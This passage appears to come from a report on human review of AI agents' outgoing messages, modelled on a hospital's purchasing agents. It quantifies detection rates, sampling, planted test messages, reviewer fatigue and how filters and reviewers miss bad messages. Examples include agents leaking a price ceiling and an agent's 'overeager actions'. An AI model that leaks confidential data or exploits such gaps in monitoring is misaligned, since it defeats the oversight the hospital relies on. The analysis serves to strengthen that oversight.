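Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked off as needing it. At the hospital, tiers based on these triggers might look like this:

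| Message | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| A reorder on the fixed form, within set limits | Releases it |
| Free text to an approved supplier, with nothing flagged | Releases it, and a person may read it later |
| New bank details, a large commitment or an unusual request | Holds it for a person |
| A password or the price ceiling | Refuses it, and the reviewer can't override this |

Claude Code has a similar top tier for certain data leaks. The classifier never approves them, so a user who wants to proceed has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

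The number of decisions depends almost entirely on which messages the hospital puts in the third row. Before auto mode, the Nuro engineer built a tool that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. That was a big relief for one programmer, but sending even 10% of the hospital's traffic to people would mean 10,000 messages a day, five times as many as its filter flags now.

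Bengio and colleagues also describe graduated autonomy, in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals. This is reasonable in principle, but a clean record can be weak evidence of reliability if the reviewers miss problems.

### Reading a sample

Instead of approving messages in advance, people can read a random sample afterwards. Let $p$ be the base rate (written $b$ in the earlier formulas) and $d$ the detection rate. Each sampled message then has a probability $pd$ of being bad and being recognised as bad. The probability that a sample of $n$ messages turns up at least one is

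$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be about $3/(pd)$. The next table shows the sample size needed and the reading time at two minutes per message. The last column uses the detection rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers. A reader who isn't delaying anyone would probably have a higher detection rate.

| Base rate | Perfect detection | 50% detection | 13.6% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 (10 hours) | 600 (20 hours) | 2,200 (73 hours) |
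| 0.1% | 3,000 (100 hours) | 6,000 (200 hours) | 22,000 (730 hours) |
| 0.01% | 30,000 (1,000 hours) | 60,000 (2,000 hours) | 220,000 (7,300 hours) |

Only 0.01% of the hospital's messages are bad, so even a perfect reader would need to read 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. Finding a bad message that the filter missed is harder still, because the filter releases about 98,000 messages a day and only one of them is bad. A perfect reader would have to read three days of released messages for the same chance.

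Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If a change to the agents' instructions made 1% of all messages mention the board's spending limit, a careful reader would probably notice within the first 300 messages sampled. A purely random sample could miss faults in an agent that writes rarely, so the hospital might take ten messages from each of its 50 agents. If half of one agent's messages were bad, a perfect reader would almost certainly find at least one among its ten. A reader who caught 13.6% of bad messages would find at least one about half the time.

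Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 messages from one agent without finding anything wrong. By the same formula, the agent's base rate of bad messages is very likely below 1.5% if the reviewer catches all of them, but could be as high as 11% if the reviewer catches only 13.6%. So the hospital needs to know the reviewer's detection rate as well as the agent's record before it relaxes approval for that agent.

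Reading messages after delivery finds patterns, but by the time someone reads the message with the price ceiling, the supplier already has it. The hospital can then correct the agent or add a rule to the filter to protect later negotiations. If reviewers instead read a random 5% of messages before delivery, they can stop at most 5% of the bad ones, because they can only stop messages in the sample. Similarly, a contractor who checked 20% of a printed report could easily miss a single classified page.

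Unlike holding messages for approval, reading them after they are sent delays nobody, so buyers have no reason to move to another channel. The reviewer can also read a whole conversation at once and notice that the mention of forty pumps on Monday and $96,000 on Thursday together reveal a price. The hospital could sensibly hold the few messages with serious consequences for approval and review a sample of the rest afterwards.

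### Planting test messages

Both sampling and graduated autonomy depend on the detection rate, which planted tests can measure. Airports have done this for years with a technique called threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-ray images of bags, the software occasionally adds an image of a weapon or bomb. After the screener reports it or lets the bag through, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result.

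An airport can therefore measure detection during real shifts, on real bags, without putting anything dangerous on a plane. Screeners also learn immediately what they missed, and seeing threats more often may offset some of the effect of real threats being rare. Airports and governments keep most of the results secret, so it is harder to establish how much the technique improves the detection of real weapons.

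For AI agents, the main example is the single dangerous prompt that Anthropic showed each of its testers. A message gate could do something similar by adding a sentence such as "our ceiling is $2,400" to a real draft and showing the altered version to the reviewer. Whatever the reviewer decided, the gate would discard the altered version and send the original through normal review. An altered real draft is better than an invented message, because a reviewer who looked up the conversation would quickly see that an invented message didn't belong to it.

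Where the hospital plants its test messages also affects what it can measure. Suppose it plants 100 bad messages ahead of the filter, the filter sends 90 to reviewers, and the reviewers block 45. The filter's sensitivity is then 90%, the reviewers' detection rate is 50%, and the gate as a whole stops 45%. If the hospital had planted the messages after the filter, it would have learned only the reviewers' detection rate.

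Planting five messages a week for each of the 14 reviewers would add only a little over two hours to the team's weekly reading. If the team caught 80% of those 70 messages, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Results for a single reviewer would take months to become that precise, so one bad week isn't good grounds for discipline.

Planted messages show only whether reviewers catch the problems that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every stated price ceiling may still miss one that the supplier can work out from two facts that are harmless on their own. The hospital should therefore add examples from real incidents and change the set often.

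### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's main AI law includes a general duty of human oversight, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

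- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Every approach in this section could fit those requirements, including sampling and a filter that leaves a few decisions to humans. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum number of approvals per person. If a company's reviewers approve everything, the company could argue that the reviewers had been warned about over-reliance and had a stop button. A regulator could reply that nobody was overseeing the system "effectively". Planted tests would be good evidence for either side.

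Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. That is more demanding than the American two-person rule for classified transfers, which doesn't require independent judgements.

None of this applies yet. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the law, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the change, says that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made compliance harder than expected. A purchasing agent that negotiates for infusion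 pumps probably isn't high-risk in either category, so a European hospital would most likely have to decide for itself how much human review its agents' messages need.

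## Estimating the traffic level at which review stops being meaningful

A hospital that has to set its own level of review needs to know how much traffic its gate can carry. Where only flagged messages reach a person, the gate stops a bad message only if the message goes through the gate, the filter flags it and the reviewer blocks it. So

$$\text{share of all bad messages stopped} = g \times s \times d$$

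where $g$ is the gated share, $s$ is the sensitivity of the filter alone, and $d$ is the reviewers' detection rate on flagged messages. With a gated share of 80%, a sensitivity of 90% and a detection rate of 80%, the gate stops 58% of bad messages. If the reviewers catch only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it stops about 10%, and even a perfect filter would raise that only to 11%.

A strong filter can also stop fewer bad messages when a weak reviewer makes the final decision. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked only 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had only flagged commands and left the decision to the testers, together they would have stopped 13% of all the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. A visible warning might have made the testers more careful, so 13% may be too low. The hospital still can't let its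 filter block everything it flags, because that would hold up about 2,000 acceptable messages a day. Its reviewers therefore spend nearly all their time approving acceptable messages, and a careless approval can release a bad one that the filter caught.

### Four conditions for meaningful review

By this formula, a reviewer who blocked every message would have a perfect detection rate, so a high score isn't enough. Review is meaningful only if:

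1. The reviewer can understand the message.
2. The detection rate is well above the false block rate.
3. Each reviewer's load stays within a limit that someone has tested.
4. Delay doesn't drive traffic to other channels.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human review helps only if the person can "independently see into the loop". To check this, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in, while the organisation records their accuracy and the time they take. The hospital could do this with ten finished negotiations. Reid and colleagues also want each handoff between agents to include a readable summary of the sender, the recipient, the task and its purpose. That would help a reviewer find the context, but the message itself could still contain the price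 ceiling.

Reviewers can't be expected to understand everything they review. Dhanorkar and Passi found that developers who review an agent's finished work rely on good-enough rules of thumb, which they regard as a necessary adaptation rather than laziness. The hospital's reviewers will probably take shortcuts too, so their review should be judged by whether those shortcuts catch planted bad messages.

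The number that counts as "well above" is a policy choice. The hospital might require a detection rate of at least 50% and a false block rate of at most 15%. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers met that standard with the three fuller screens but not with the short description. A manager shouldn't wait for proof of outright rubber stamping, because even if the false block rate were precisely known to be 3%, it would take about 700 planted messages to show reliably that a detection rate of 5% was higher.

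The load limit should differ by type of message, as Reid and colleagues recommend, because a contract takes more attention to review than a delivery date. An audit of recent orders would test the last condition.

### Ten reviewers at three levels of traffic

Suppose the hospital has ten reviewers and lets each of them review 50 messages a day. They can review 500 between them, and the traffic they can cover is

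$$\text{messages per day} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{daily limit}}{\text{escalation rate}}$$

That gives 500 messages a day if the filter escalates everything, 50,000 if it escalates 1% and 500,000 if it escalates 0.1%.

The daily limit of 50 is an assumption based on Anthropic's study, in which testers had nearly stopped catching dangerous commands after 50 prompts. That study counted prompts in a session, not in a working day, so reviewers who take breaks might manage several sessions a day. But the testers were already doing badly by the 50th prompt, so a safe limit could be lower. On Turan's assumed fatigue curve, a reviewer's average detection rate over 50 reviews is 67% if tiring starts after ten reviews, 87% if it starts after 25 and 100% if it starts after 50. Turan calls the model optimistic because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

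At this limit, reviewers lose attention well before they run out of time. Fifty two-minute reviews take 100 minutes, and a reviewer with six productive hours could spend seven minutes on each message. Queues would stay short, at least during the day.

A lower escalation rate means a higher cut-off for the filter, which makes it miss more. To estimate how much more, suppose the filter's risk scores follow two normal curves, like the suspicion scores in the earlier model of a reviewer. A filter that flags 90% of bad messages and 2% of acceptable ones has averages 3.34 standard deviations apart. Its sensitivity at any cut-off is then

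$$s = \Phi(3.34 - z)$$

where $z$ is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average acceptable message, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$. Escalating 1% of messages puts $z$ at 2.33 and sensitivity at 84%. Escalating 0.1% puts $z$ at 3.11 and sensitivity at 59%.

The next table assumes that one message in 10,000 is bad, that all traffic goes through the gate, and that reviewers catch 80% of the bad messages they see.

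| Messages a day | Escalation rate | Bad messages a day | Missed by the filter | Missed by reviewers | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 20.5 | 5.9 | 47% |

The reviewers make 500 decisions a day in every row, and tests of their work would give the same result in each. But the gate lets through one bad message every 100 days in the top row and 26 a day in the bottom row, mostly because the filter never flagged them.

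The constant 80% detection rate is probably too high for the top row. With everything escalated, each reviewer would see a bad message about once in 200 days, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In the bottom row, each reviewer would see about three a day. If rarity cut detection in the top row to 13.6%, the gate would stop a smaller share of bad messages at 500 total messages a day than at 500,000.

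The hospital's 100,000 messages a day fall between the lower two rows. If each reviewer handled 50 flags a day, the hospital would need 41 reviewers for its 2,009 daily flags, not the 14 estimated from reading time alone. With ten reviewers, it could escalate only 0.5% of messages, which would lower the filter's sensitivity from 90% to 77%. The filter would then miss more than two of the day's ten bad messages instead of one.

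### Escalation rates in practice

How often people intervene varies widely between real systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If a person has to review one step in ten, ten reviewers can cover 5,000 steps a day.

The same paper cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Ten reviewers could handle about 1,280 items a day from the first system and 1,690 from the second. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to staffing, and the hospital should measure how much review each system needs to reach its target.

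OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is near the other extreme. According to IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for people to examine, an escalation rate of 0.01% or less. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer version with four automatic layers before any human response, from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation.

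At a rate of 0.01%, ten reviewers could cover five million messages a day, but in the model above the hospital's filter would catch only about 32% of bad messages. OpenAI's monitor may be much better. It flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice, so the number it missed is unknown. It also reviews sessions after they happen, whereas a release gate has to decide before a message is delivered.

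### How long spare capacity lasts

If traffic grows at a steady percentage rate and the escalation rate stays the same, then

$$\text{time until saturation} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{capacity}}{\text{present load}}\right)$$

Suppose the ten reviewers now get 31 flagged messages a day and can handle 16 times as many. Traffic can then double four times before they reach their limit, which takes 16 months if it doubles every four months. Hiring 90 more reviewers would allow another 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, and cost an extra $36,000 a day at $50 an hour. Cutting the escalation rate from 1% to 0.1% would add the same amount of time without hiring anyone, but it would lower the filter's sensitivity from 84% to 59%.

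The four-month doubling is a scenario, because there is no public growth rate for messages between different organisations' agents. The nearest measurements are of other agent activity. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures the text that AI tools, mainly its coding agent Codex, produced for its employees. From November 2025 to June 2026, the median user's output rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. On the public web, DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counted 17.7 billion requests from AI agents across the security company's network, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports a further 41.5% rise in the third quarter. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) found 27% growth in August.

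| Growth rate | Doubling time | How long 16-fold capacity lasts | Extra time from ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per user, OpenAI research | 1.2 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Output per user, OpenAI legal | 1.9 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Agents' web requests, HUMAN Security, August | 2.9 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Scenario | 4 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| Agents' web requests, DataDome, third quarter | 6 months | 24 months | 20 months |

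OpenAI's rates are probably near the top of what any organisation will see, since its staff get early access to new models. Its other measures also rose quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that total agent running time in the research organisation was less than total human working time before June, but 3.1 times human working time by mid-August. That implies the ratio doubled in about six weeks or less. In the chart that Willison describes, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $50 in April to $600 in late August. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports $2,400 in October. Spending isn't a count of messages, though, and Willison suspects that access to a new model caused the jump in late July.

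The web figures are a weak guide to message traffic between agents because they count visits to websites. Meta's crawlers made about half of the requests that DataDome recorded in the third quarter.

Growth is also rarely smooth. Pogorelec reports that traffic from AI agents that use a web browser rose from 12.5 million requests in August to 58.2 million in September, partly because Meta released an agent called Muse. That is 2.2 doublings in one month, more than half of the four that a 16-fold reserve allows. Traffic from another agent, Comet, fell 65% between July and September.

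Purchasing traffic could jump similarly. Reid and colleagues report that agents made by the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still answer on the suppliers' side. If the suppliers switched to agents, replies that now take hours could arrive in seconds, and the hospital could not predict the change from past traffic. It should therefore act well before its reviewers reach their limit. When they are at half of capacity, one more doubling of traffic would bring them to that limit, and at the rate seen among OpenAI's researchers, the hospital would have five weeks to hire and train people.

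### Better reviewers or less traffic

The next table keeps the ten reviewers and their limit of 500 reviews a day but varies how many bad messages they catch. The last column gives the highest traffic level at which the gate still stops half of all bad messages. I use half as an arbitrary minimum.

| Detection rate | Share stopped at 500 a day | At 50,000 a day | At 500,000 a day | Most messages a day with half stopped |
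|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 14% | 11% | 8% | Never reaches half |
| 45% | 45% | 38% | 27% | Never reaches half |
| 60% | 60% | 51% | 35% | 55,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 47% | 370,000 |

Reviewers who catch 80% of the bad messages they see stop a larger share of all bad messages at 500,000 messages a day than reviewers who catch 13.6% stop at 500 a day. The weaker reviewers can't stop half of the bad messages however far traffic falls or however many more people are hired, unless hiring also improves their detection rate. Raising detection from 60% to 80% lets the same ten people cover nearly seven times the traffic. The hospital would need about 67 reviewers to get that increase by hiring alone.

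This comparison depends on a reasonably good filter. If the filter's sensitivity at 0.1% escalation were below 17%, the weaker reviewers at 500 messages a day would stop the larger share. A word list's sensitivity could easily be that low, judging by the word searches in Blair and Maron's study.

The number of bad messages delivered still depends heavily on volume. At 500,000 messages a day, the better reviewers' gate delivers 26 bad messages daily, while the weaker reviewers' gate, at 500 messages a day, delivers about one every three weeks. If a single leaked password could do serious damage, the hospital should care more about the number of bad messages delivered than about the share.

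The percentages in the table also hold only if no messages bypass the gate. If the gated share were 80%, each percentage would be a fifth lower. With a detection rate of 60%, the gate would then stop at most 48% of bad messages, even at low traffic.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs to this estimate are measurements of related activity, findings from studies of other approval tasks, and guesses. None comes from a working gate between different organisations' agents.

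| Input | Status |
|---|---|
| Growth in agents' output and web requests | Measured, but not for messages between organisations |
| Detection rates of 13.6%, 45% and 60% | Borrowed from people approving agents' actions |
| Detection rate of 80% | A guess at what good reviewers could do, slightly above the 76% that volunteers reached when half the requests were bad |
| Filter that flags 90% of bad messages and 2% of acceptable ones | A guess; Claude Code's classifier caught 83% of overeager actions with 0.4% false alarms |
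| Sensitivity at lower escalation rates | A guess that depends on the normal curves |
| Two minutes per review | Reading speed borrowed from ordinary text, the rest a guess |
| Limit of 50 reviews a day | A guess based on prompts in a session |
| One bad message in 10,000 | A guess |
| Gated share | A guess |

An error in the daily limit is easy to correct for, because doubling the limit doubles the traffic that ten reviewers can cover. The filter's sensitivity at 0.1% escalation is much less certain, because it depends on the far tail of the score distribution, where real scores are least likely to follow a normal curve. A few bad messages with very ordinary wording could lower the sensitivity far below 59%.

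The hospital could replace most of these guesses within a few months by planting messages and auditing its orders. It could also learn when its reviewers start to tire by comparing how they handle messages planted early and late in a shift. The base rate of bad messages would still be hard to measure because they are so rare.

### Matching review to traffic

The effect of these limits depends on the kind of message. Ten reviewers can read every change of bank details in full, because even a large hospital gets few of them. The number of reorders on a fixed form can grow without adding to the approval work.

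Free-form conversation is the hardest to review because the hospital can't approve its content in advance. A person can decide only on exceptions, as with OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents, which can pause a session and ask the user to review it before work continues. A release gate could similarly pause a whole negotiation, so that the reviewer sees the conversation rather than one line. Each decision would take longer, but at 50 decisions a day the reviewers have the time.

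| Type of traffic | Example at the hospital | Human review it can sustain | What ten reviewers can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare high-stakes releases | New bank details or a large commitment | A person reads every message in full before release | 500 messages a day, or 250 if two people judge each one independently |
| Routine structured messages | Reorders on a fixed form | People approve the form and its permitted values, then read a sample of messages after delivery | No fixed ceiling, as long as the form has no free text |
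| Free-form conversation | A price negotiation | A filter checks every message, a person decides on the few it holds, and others read a sample of whole conversations later | About 50,000 messages a day at 1% escalation, with less time for sampling as the queue fills |
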